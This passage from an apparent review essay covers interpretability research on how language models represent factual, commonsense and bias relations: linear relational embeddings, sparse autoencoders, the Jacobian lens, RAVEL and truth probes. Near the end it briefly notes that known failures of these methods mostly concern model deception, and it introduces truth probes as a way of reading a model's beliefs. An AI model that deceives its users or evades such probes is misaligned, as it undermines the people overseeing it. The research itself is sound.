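Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top answer. To test whether the model uses what the map extracts, Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards. This is how they made GPT-J say that Davis plays the guitar. They took the final state $o'$ for a guitarist and calculated

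$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that keeps only its strongest directions, because an exact inverse would amplify noise. They then added $\Delta s$ to the state for Davis. Their second measure, causality, is how often such an edit makes the new object the model's top answer.

Causality averaged 0.81 in GPT-J and was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. A map that is too inaccurate to predict the answer can therefore still show how to edit the hidden state to change that answer.

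An LRE can also recover a fact that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the statement a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, compared with 54% for the LRE applied to the last mention of the subject.

### Eight commonsense relations without events or causes

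Hernandez and colleagues wrote the linguistic, bias, and commonsense relations themselves. The averages below use their reported GPT-J scores for each relation and weight all relations equally.

| Category | Relations | Examples | Mean faithfulness | Mean causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
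| Bias (six scored) | 7 | 213 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

By these averages, commonsense relations are easier to decode than factual ones. This is surprising given the tracing results, but the choice of relations explains much of the difference.

| Commonsense relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of matter of a substance | 3 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Broader category of an object | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
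| Outside colour of a fruit | 9 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Inside colour of a fruit | 6 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of a word | 3 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Where someone with an occupation works | 24 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Type of person suited to a task | 32 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Tool for a task | 51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

None of these eight relations links events or causes, as ConceptNet's Causes and HasPrerequisite do, or describes what people want and how they react, as some of ATOMIC's do. Most concern stable properties that a children's encyclopedia might list, and the dataset gives each subject only one answer.

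The scores also cover only the answers that GPT-J got right. It matched the dataset's answer for about ten fruits on inside colour and about 12 on outside colour, so a different result for one fruit changes those scores by eight to ten percentage points. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a fruit can have several colours, but argue that this doesn't affect their results because they study the colour the model predicts. That is fair as a description of the map, but the filter still removes any fruit for which the model gives a correct colour that differs from the dataset's.

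Scoring only the first token can inflate faithfulness. GPT-J's faithfulness of 0.64 for the university a person attended is probably too high, because many of the answers begin with "University". The 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens.

### Why company CEOs and tools both fit badly

Faithfulness varies much more within each category than between categories. Among the factual relations, it is 0.92 for a country's largest city and 0.88 for its capital, but 0.07 for a person's father and 0.06 for a company's CEO. GPT-J can name the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 0.06 for the CEO relation. They conclude that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear process for these answers. The relation between a task and its tool, which is roughly UsedFor in reverse, was the least linear of the commonsense relations.

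Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the number of possible answers may matter, since the worst relations mostly have names of people or companies as their answers. Grouping their results by the number of different answers in the dataset supports this:

| Different answers in the dataset | Factual | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0.64 (3 relations) | 0.76 (5 relations) |
| 11 to 99 | 0.54 (18 relations) | 0.44 (3 relations) |
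| 100 or more | 0.18 (5 relations) | none |

Commonsense relations seem to lead overall largely because their answer lists are short. In the middle row, they do slightly worse than factual relations, although three relations are too few to support a firm conclusion. Part of the pattern is chance, because a poor map will still often be right when there are only three options.

The number of different answers can't be the whole explanation. Linear maps decode capitals very well, even though each of the 24 capitals in the dataset belongs to a different country, just as nearly every CEO belongs to a different company.

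CEOs and tools may also fit badly for different reasons. A company usually has one CEO, so an LRE that gives another name is wrong, but people can often use several tools for the same task. If a model gives "saw" a probability of 40% and "axe" 35% for cutting wood, and the LRE reverses their order, faithfulness counts this as a complete failure even though it has kept nearly all of the relevant information. The causal results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Edits succeeded 76% of the time for tools and only 31% of the time for CEOs, but an edit can succeed for other reasons.

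### Stereotypes as correct answers

Four of the seven bias relations cover the gender people associate with an occupation, a personal characteristic, a first name or a university degree. The other three cover the age people associate with an occupation, and the birthplace and religion they associate with a name. The expected answer is the stereotype, so "man" counts as correct for "doctor".

LREs fitted these relations better than any other category. For occupation and gender, faithfulness was 0.98 and every causal edit worked. These scores don't measure how biased GPT-J is, because the filter removes any occupation for which the model doesn't give the stereotyped answer. A less biased model would have fewer items in the test but could get the same score. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't fit a map for university degrees, apparently because GPT-J gave too few of the expected answers.

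The high scores show that linear decodability has little to do with whether an answer is true. Faithfulness measures how well the map matches the model, not the world, so a strong association between "doctor" and "man" counts the same as one between France and Paris. The same concern applies to ConceptNet entries that record only an association, such as the one between popcorn and watching a movie.

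A linear map also produces an answer for every subject, even one the model knows nothing about. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests whether models make up answers more often for more linear relations, using 15 relations and questions the models had no evidence to answer. They did, instead of declining to answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models. One interpretation is that a model that can linearly map a name to a country will do so even for a name it has never seen. With only 15 relations, another property correlated with linearity could also explain the result.

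### How often the subject and object appear together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training text. They counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations occurred together in the public training data of two OLMo models and in the training data of GPT-J. Across relations and stages of training, these counts correlated with causality at 0.82 in the OLMo models. Counts of the subject alone correlated at 0.66, and counts of the object alone at 0.59.

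In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, causality was usually above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a one-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't seem to matter when in training a relation reached the threshold, since frequent relations already had good LREs at the earliest checkpoint.

Frequency also helps explain the difference between capitals and CEOs, because countries and their capitals appear together very often. But a model can know a relation well without representing it linearly. The larger OLMo model correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues say it is an open question how models recall such facts.

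These are correlations, and frequent relations differ from rare ones in other ways. A stronger test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often certain pairs appear.

Merullo and colleagues left out the non-factual relations because counting them is difficult. A passage that contains both "France" and "Paris" probably says or implies something about the capital, but "pilot" and "man" can appear together for many reasons. The same would be true of many commonsense pairs, such as "wood" and "saw". As Boratko and colleagues suggested, people also tend not to write down what everyone knows. A commonsense pair could therefore appear together thousands of times but in few sentences that express the relation. It isn't clear whether the number of co-occurrences or the number of sentences expressing the relation would predict linearity.

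### What a subject is known for

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue that linearity depends mainly on how the model represents the subject. They tested this with a measure that doesn't use the relation. Their entity lens, adapted from the more general Jacobian lens, estimates what a model is ready to output about an entity before it receives a specific question.

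They put the subject in a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and do the same with eight reference subjects of the same type. The main version of the lens then calculates

$$\text{EL}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i (s - s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the state for a reference country and $J_i$ is the Jacobian there. Subtracting $s_i$ removes some of what all the countries have in common. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary, and Rohweder and colleagues check where the model's answer to the relation's question falls in that ranking. For capitals, the answer typically comes about seventh. For company CEOs, it comes about 32,000th.

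On OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations. The correlation changed very little after adjusting for the number of subjects that share an answer or for how common the answer's token is, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out. The simplest interpretation is that a relation is linear when its answer is among the model's strongest associations with the subject. For example, Paris is prominent in a model's representation of France, but a company is rarely best known for its CEO's name.

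That correlation varies with the scoring, the model and the neutral prompt. Two of the relations have years as answers, and OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space before each year, so the original scoring compared one space with another. Before Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the correlation was only 0.42. Across seven models, it ranged from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.74 for OLMo. In Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral prompt. Simply decoding the subject's hidden state in the same model did better than the lens, with a correlation of 0.79. This method also ignores the relation, so its result supports the broader argument.

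The lens predicts faithfulness worst at the extremes. Hardly any name is known mainly for its gender, even if the model has clearly learned the association. But an LRE can do well without the answer being prominent, because there are only two genders to choose from. For parents and CEOs, faithfulness was even lower than the lens predicted.

The lens is also unreliable for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between its ranking and the LRE's was 0.24. One reason is that the model may associate the name with something else. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to a Brazilian rabbi, Henry Sobel. For a star called "rho01 Cnc", the top tokens were about computer-controlled machining.

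Their 28 relations include none of the dataset's eight commonsense relations, because they kept only relations whose subjects are named entities. Comparing their list with the full dataset shows that 25 of the 28 are factual and three are bias relations about first names. All six linguistic relations and one factual relation, the country a food comes from, are also missing.

The exclusion makes sense for some of these. Rohweder and colleagues say that "is known for" doesn't suit words or abstract subjects such as tasks and occupations, which explains the exclusion of four of the commonsense relations. The other four have fruits, substances and everyday objects as subjects, which aren't on their list of excluded types, and "Bananas are known for" is a good prompt.

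The existing relation starts from the task, so testing UsedFor with everyday objects as subjects would be particularly informative. A hammer's use is probably one of the most prominent things about it, so this explanation predicts that UsedFor should be fairly linear in that direction. If the two directions gave very different scores, the low score for tools would be better evidence about how models represent tasks than about how they represent uses in general.

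### Wording and several possible answers

If linearity is a property of the subject's state, rewording the question shouldn't change faithfulness much. Hernandez and colleagues found this for the four relations they tested. For example, faithfulness ranged from 0.84 to 0.87 across four ways of asking for a country's capital, and from 0.41 to 0.46 across three ways of asking about an occupation.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found more varied effects. They use a broader definition of a relation from *All or None* (2024), under which the subject can be a whole sentence and the relation can be any question about it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B about the tense, truthfulness, language and subjectivity of sentences. Rewording changed how linear the answers were only in some cases.

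The two results are compatible because the papers used different kinds of rewording. Hernandez and colleagues changed only the question, while one of Valer and colleagues' rewordings also changed the permitted answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False".

Valer and colleagues also replaced the Jacobian, which they consider a crude approximation, with a small linear classifier. It sees only the hidden state for the sentence and has to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives when it also sees the question. If $p$ is the model's distribution over the permitted answers and $q$ is the classifier's, training minimizes the average of

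$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For tense, the average was about 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma, so the same relation can be close to linear in one model and less so in another. Truthfulness was also largely linear, while the results for language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model. The best layer varied as well. Surface features were easiest to decode in early layers and more abstract ones in the middle.

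The measure doesn't require the model to be right. Llama often failed to recognize subjective sentences, but a linear classifier could still predict the model's wrong answers from its middle layers. Because the classifier learns from many examples, it may pick up patterns that the model doesn't use, a weakness that LREs avoid. Valer and colleagues don't intervene on the model to check for this.

Comparing distributions is attractive for commonsense relations. In the earlier example of cutting wood, a classifier that gives "axe" 40% and "saw" 35% would get a nearly perfect score. A researcher could list the accepted tools for each task and test whether a linear map reproduces the model's probabilities over the whole list. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their method. The truthfulness question is also close to Gupta and colleagues' plausibility task, so the same approach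 could test plausibility judgments in a newer model without fine-tuning it.

### Maps that work for more than one relation

The explanations so far treat each relation in the dataset as a separate computation in the model. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. If the map for one relation also gives the right answers for another, the model may not distinguish the two as the dataset does.

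Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a characteristic and a university degree all scored about 0.65 on one another's subjects, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted to them. Several relations with countries as answers also formed a group. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a general property of its subject, such as a gender or a country, and doesn't represent the specific relation.

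The two fruit relations are the clearest commonsense case. The map for a fruit's inside colour worked about as well on its outside colour, and vice versa. Both scored only about 0.3, well below the figures in the table above. That may be because Christ and colleagues compare the map's answer with the dataset rather than the model's prediction, and GPT-J gets many of these colours wrong. Still, the maps seem to miss the relation scheme's distinction between inside and outside colour.

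Some of the overlap comes from the scoring. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as the original adjective. A map that copies the start of the word can do well on both.

Christ and colleagues also trained a compact model to generate the maps for all 47 relations. It had fewer than a million parameters, compared with about 788 million for separate matrices, and scored higher than LREs fitted from eight examples. On an expanded set of 79 relations, it scored 0.42 on new subjects, while always guessing the most common answer scored 0.30. But it could produce a good map for a new relation only when its training data included a very similar relation. The exception was a set of arithmetic relations, such as adding six, where it scored 0.96 on new relations.

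An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests how related maps can still give different answers. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, they combined the matrix $W$ from the largest-city map with the constant $b$ from the capital map. This hybrid gave 12 correct capitals, as many as the capital map itself, and the constant alone gave none. So $W$ may bring out whatever is prominent about a country, including several cities, while $b$ selects the kind of answer needed. The reverse combination gave eight largest cities instead of 12, so the division isn't perfect.

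### Neurons that respond to a relation

If part of the computation depends on the relation and not the subject, individual neurons may perform that part. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons in two Llama-2 models in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. For each of 12 factual relations from the same dataset, they scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its output distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They then set the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons for each relation to zero, which is fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in the smaller model.

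Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy for most relations on 50 held-out prompts whose subjects hadn't appeared in the search. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers, roughly where studies using causal tracing and LREs have found information about facts.

Some of these neurons were shared between relations. The sets for a person's mother and father had 2,053 neurons in common, though those relations also share many subjects. Switching off the neurons for a person's sport hurt answers about the position they play. Sometimes switching off one relation's neurons improved answers about another. Accuracy on the relation itself usually stayed above zero, so a few thousand neurons don't hold everything the model needs. The two models showed different patterns of interference, even though they had the same training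 data.

The held-out prompts used new subjects but the same wording, so some of the neurons may respond to a word such as "CEO" or to the subject being a company. Liu and colleagues found that some of the neurons also matter in other languages, so these are less likely to be responding to one English word, but they may still be responding to the type of subject.

Liu and colleagues restricted their search to relations with more than 300 facts to make the results more reliable. This excluded every commonsense relation in the dataset, the largest of which has 76 examples. ConceptNet has thousands of UsedFor triples, which would provide enough prompts for a commonsense version of the search. Deciding whether the model had answered correctly would be harder, because Liu and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model's first two tokens matched the single listed answer, and an object can have several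 uses.

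## Methods that find features without a list of relations

Liu and colleagues could find neurons only for the 12 relations they chose to look for. Researchers could instead search a model's hidden states for whatever structure is there and name it afterwards. If models represent uses, causes and social situations in some regular way, this search might find those representations without a list of relations from ConceptNet or Wikidata.

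### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few ingredients at a time. In a common version, it turns a hidden state $h$ into a set of activations $f_i$ and then into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training minimizes

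$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, so each state becomes a sum of a few features out of thousands or millions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 researchers could apply the method to models with billions of parameters.

Training uses no relation scheme and produces directions without names. To name a feature, someone has to read the texts that activate it most strongly or ask a language model to describe them, which reintroduces human categories. We can't tell from the label "hammer" whether a feature represents what a hammer is for, where people keep one, or only the word.

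*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines a million features from halfway through Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. One feature, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", responds to phrases such as "strictly positive". Another responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. A list of relations would not include page ranges, so the method finds features that such a list would miss. But much of what it finds concerns details of the text like these rather than knowledge about the world.

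### The Dallas graph

An attribution graph shows how features work together on one prompt. Researchers record which features are active, estimate how much each contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep the strongest links. They can then change some features to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to lead to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model takes an intermediate step.

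The example also consists of two ordinary encyclopedic triples, (Dallas, located in, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). The researchers grouped related features by hand under names such as "Texas". They found the features without a relation scheme but tested them with a question that can be answered from Wikidata.

### What a model is ready to say

The main method in Gurnee and colleagues' paper, the Jacobian lens, avoids the labelling step by turning a hidden state directly into a ranked list of words. Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over eight subjects of one relation. The lens averages them over 1,000 ordinary texts, with no relation in mind:

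$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in the state at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ affects the final-layer state at that token and later ones. The model's matrix $W_U$ turns a final-layer state into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those the hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later in the text.

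For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly in the intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. This prompt involves the same two steps as the Dallas example, but the knowledge is common and the answer is a single number. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

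The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would be weak evidence of an intermediate step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

### Everyday situations in the lens

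Some readouts look more like ConceptNet's Causes or ATOMIC's inferences about people. In one pair of prompts, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. While the model was still processing that sentence, the top words included "safe" for the smaller dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the larger one. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the readout gave "pain" and "now" for both doses.

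In nine other prompts, the user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at or near the top before the model began its reply. The researchers chose these words in advance, so the test confirms only a reaction they expected and can't show what else the model might have inferred. They also report no swaps on the overdose or bereavement prompts, so it isn't clear whether the replies depended on these words.

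The lens also leaves out the relation. When a list of animals began with "shark", the readout after that word included "fish", "ocean", "whale" and "submarine". A person knows that a shark is a fish and lives in the ocean, while a submarine is only found in the same place, but the readout doesn't mark these differences. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without showing how the model connects them. A word list is therefore even less specific than a ConceptNet triple.

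An experimental extension, the oracle lens, produces short phrases instead. For the overdose prompt, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!", which connects a cause with a property. But the method requires training two more models, and its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in a set of rescaled hidden states from Haiku 4.5.

### Countries work better than animals

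Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap would change the answers to several questions about the same subject. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about the capital, the main language and the continent. They used four kinds of subject, with four questions about each and 12 swaps per question.

| Subject | Swaps that gave the expected answer |
|---|---|
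| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Within the middle row, swaps worked some of the time for months and rarely for animals. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. The spider example may therefore be unusually successful, although the model had to infer the animal in that example, while these prompts named the subject.

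Anthropic's public summary of the research illustrates this flexibility with France's capital, currency and continent, which belong to the most successful category. As with the Dallas example, readers who know only this main example would have little idea how well the method works on ordinary cases.

This difference doesn't establish that models store knowledge of countries in another way. The swaps failed mostly when the subject's word direction was already weak in the hidden state before the swap. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may do the computation elsewhere, or that its representation of a number may not align with the direction for the word. The second explanation could apply to animals too. The researchers also had to decide which facts about a country or an animal the questions should test, which in effect meant writing a small relation scheme.

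### Knowledge the lens can miss

A model can use knowledge without being ready to say it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions from a model's states, except those for words it was about to output, and tested the model on 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions and judgments of grammaticality, but fell sharply on multi-step questions and free-answer trivia. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't depend on these directions, but the trivia result suggests that this may be true mainly when the model can choose from a list.

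This matters for commonsense knowledge because Gupta and colleagues' plausibility task also requires the model to recognize an answer, not produce one. A model might reject "A man swallows a paintball" without "choke" or "inedible" ranking highly in the lens. Their absence would be weak evidence about whether the model knows what people can swallow.

The lens is also hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. In GPT-2 XL, that range includes the early layers that Gupta and colleagues found important for plausibility and layer 15, where Meng and colleagues found the largest average effect at the subject. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the lens may be weakest in the layers where tracing has located much of the relevant processing. A later variant, the R-Lens, may help. According to *U-Space* (2026), it limits the errors that build up in calculating the Jacobian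 and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

### RAVEL scores features against human attributes

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL* to test whether a feature that a researcher has found captures anything distinct. For example, to test the part of a hidden state thought to carry a city's country, the researcher replaces that part for Paris with the matching part for Tokyo. The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, and its answers about Paris's other attributes should stay the same.

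RAVEL covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Attributes |
|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |

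This list is broader than most datasets in this field. Cities and laureates account for 11 of the 23 attributes, and eight attributes of physical objects and occupations resemble commonsense or bias relations. But the list doesn't cover what objects are for, what events cause or what people want, and the closest attribute is an occupation's duty.

The test also assumes that good features follow these divisions. A feature for ripeness, for example, might change both the colour and the texture of a fruit. It could be one of the model's most useful features for fruit, but it would do badly on RAVEL because it doesn't separate the two attributes. Even for cities, if a model's output moves Paris to Japan, it makes sense for the continent to change as well.

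SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes RAVEL, so features found without a relation scheme can still score better or worse depending on how well they fit one. Anyone comparing autoencoders on this test should check which entity types it used, since a result for cities and laureates wouldn't show how well the features work for objects.

Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison of lenses has a similar requirement. They chose prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance, and each concept had to be a single token. The resulting score is clear, but a lens gets no credit for finding a concept the researchers hadn't thought of.

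### Frames as a target that isn't a triple

Researchers can also choose a target that doesn't fit a triple. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (Asghari and Nenno, 2025) studies frames, which are broad ways of understanding a situation. The "strict father" frame treats authority as a matter of discipline, while the "nurturing parent" frame treats it as a matter of care. A story can evoke either without naming it.

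Language models wrote about 300 texts for ten such frames, and two annotators judged whether each text evoked the intended frame. Their initial agreement was 88%. About 70% of the texts passed, so if the 88% refers to this judgment, kappa would be roughly 0.7. That would be above the 0.45 that Becker and colleagues report for ConceptNet relations, but checking one proposed frame is much easier than choosing among 37 relations.

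For causal tracing, Asghari and Nenno had to turn each frame into a statement with a short answer. They gave Llama-3-8B the prompt 'In the "strict father" frame, misbehavior is met with' and traced the answer "punishment". For the nurturing parent frame, the answer was "empathy". They found the two familiar locations, which were early layers at the last token of the frame's name and later layers at the end of the prompt.

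This is one prompt per frame, and each is essentially a triple. The model could complete the prompt because it has read about the theory, or because "strict" suggests punishment. Neither would show how the model recognizes the frame in a story that doesn't mention it. In a separate test, the same model was poor at telling the frames apart and gave 81% of the strict-father texts a high score for "nurturing parent". Some overlap is reasonable, since a father who checks his child's homework could fit both.

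In a second, more relevant experiment, Asghari and Nenno trained simple classifiers on the hidden states for whole texts at layer 17. Using just one of the state's 4,096 numbers, they separated strict-father texts from controls with an F1 score of 0.81 and nurturing-parent texts with a score of 0.88. Each score comes from about 16 held-out texts, so a single mistake changes it considerably. They also warn that the classifier may rely on shortcuts. "Father" was the most common word in the strict-father texts and appeared in all of them, while the controls were about other frames, such as nature being beyond human control. Adding stories that are about fathers but evoke neither frame would make a much better test.

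### How a result about facts became one about common sense

Asghari and Nenno explain their interest in tracing by citing *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which they say Meng and colleagues showed that the feed-forward layer is where "much of the common-sense knowledge of the model is stored". That paper tested facts, not commonsense knowledge such as what knives are for or how people react to a compliment.

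They may have meant "common-sense" loosely, as another term for general knowledge, and the wording has little effect on their own results because they ran a new trace. But it extends the original finding about named entities to a kind of knowledge that the experiment didn't include, and it turns an average effect of restoring hidden states into a statement about where knowledge is stored. A reader who relied on this sentence could reasonably conclude that the question about commonsense knowledge was settled in 2022.

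### What discovery can settle about coverage

Finding one unlisted feature shows that a list is incomplete. The overdose readout is similarly useful because it shows a judgment about danger that the user hadn't asked for.

Failing to find something is much weaker evidence than finding it. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change with the random seed among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. If two autoencoders trained on the same model produce different features, neither set can be a complete inventory of what the model knows. The lens has a fixed vocabulary, but most of it is single words and parts of words, and many uses and causes take a phrase to describe.

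The lens directions also account for no more than 10% of the variation in hidden states, but the lens may be more complete for some purposes than that figure suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split their representations of intermediate concepts into a part that the lens captures and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed 61% of answers, while swapping the remainder changed 28%, or only 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the lens directions. The part that the lens captures therefore mattered more than the remainder for two-step questions, but we can't infer from this how much it matters for judging what is plausible.

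Measuring coverage also requires a list of common uses, whether from ConceptNet or a new survey, because coverage is the share of those uses that a set of features captures. Feature discovery can add to that list and suggest better ways to divide it, but can't replace it.

Researchers could adapt the country experiment to everyday objects with single-token names, such as a knife and a hammer, swapping one for the other in questions about use, material, usual location and category. They would include only objects whose word directions are as strong in the hidden states as those for countries, and score each answer against a full list of acceptable ones. If swaps still changed answers about material but not answers about use, that would be evidence that the two relations differ, since neither the choice of objects nor a short answer key could easily explain the result.

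## Safety-relevant knowledge that encyclopedic relations leave out

The uses of objects and the effects of actions also matter for safety, because a model can't warn people about a danger it can't predict. Researchers developed most of the tracing, editing and decoding methods on facts about cities, companies and famous people, where errors are rarely dangerous. These methods might fail on knowledge about harm. The documented failures mostly concern deception, and there is little evidence on whether the methods work for the everyday knowledge that ConceptNet and ATOMIC describe.

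### Kinds of harm and the relations that describe them

A model asked for help cleaning a bathroom may need several kinds of knowledge to detect a danger, and the relation schemes cover some of these better than others.

| What the model needs to know | ConceptNet | ATOMIC | Nearest Wikidata property |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an action leads to | Causes, HasSubevent | xEffect, oEffect | has effect |
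| What people can do with an object | UsedFor, CapableOf | ObjectUse | has use |
| What has to be in place first | HasPrerequisite | xNeed, HinderedBy | no general one |
| How other people will react | CausesDesire, in part | oReact, oWant | none |
| Whether people find an act acceptable | none | xAttr, indirectly | none for unwritten norms |

Neither ConceptNet nor ATOMIC has a relation for social norms, although ATOMIC's xAttr comes close when it records that someone who does a certain thing seems rude. The choice between UsedFor and ObjectUse also matters, because many accidents involve an unusual use of an object, such as standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb, and only ObjectUse clearly covers such uses.

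Household bleach contains sodium hypochlorite. This is an ordinary encyclopedic fact that fits Wikidata's "has part(s)" property, and anyone can check it on the label. Mixing bleach with some other cleaners produces toxic gas, a fact that belongs under Causes. Its subject is an action involving two products, and the outcome depends on which other cleaner is used. The triple (bleach, has effect, toxic gas) would be misleading because it omits the other cleaner. A Wikidata editor could add the other cleaner as a qualifier, but a dataset of bare triples would probably lose it.

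The second fact is still easy to verify in any chemistry reference. Some causal knowledge about hazards can therefore be checked about as reliably as facts about capital cities, unlike the ConceptNet entry listing popcorn as a requirement for watching a movie. This makes hazards better material for research on commonsense relations than one might expect.

A model could encode what bleach contains and still suggest a dangerous mixture. It could also repeat the familiar warning against mixing bleach with other cleaners without connecting it to any ingredient. A test that covers only what bleach contains would miss both problems.

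### Truth probes trained on simple facts

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes one of a model's hidden states and estimates whether the statement the model has just read is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained such probes on LLaMA-2 models with simple statements about which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. Their simplest probe compares two averages:

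$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta^{T} h)$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average hidden states at the final punctuation mark of true and false statements, and $\sigma$ turns the score for a new state $h$ into a number between 0 and 1.

In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Marks and Tegmark also took $\theta$ from a probe trained on city statements and their negations, and added it to the hidden states of false translations. This moved the 13-billion-parameter model's true-or-false output 85% of the way towards its output for true translations. Subtracting $\theta$ from the hidden states of true translations moved the output 97% of the way towards the one for false translations.

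The probes might have been detecting likely text instead of truth, since "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements, for which the true version is often less likely than the false one. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these, so the truth probes seem to detect more than likelihood.

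The paper excludes deception and cases where a model gives a false answer because the user asked for one. It also acknowledges that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", which matters a good deal for safety. Most people are right about where Paris is, but a dangerous home remedy is dangerous partly because many people believe it works. A probe trained on cities could label the claim that the remedy works as true, and its accuracy on cities would not reveal this problem.

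### Transfer to reasoning, common sense and ethics

Later papers mostly report results as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards.

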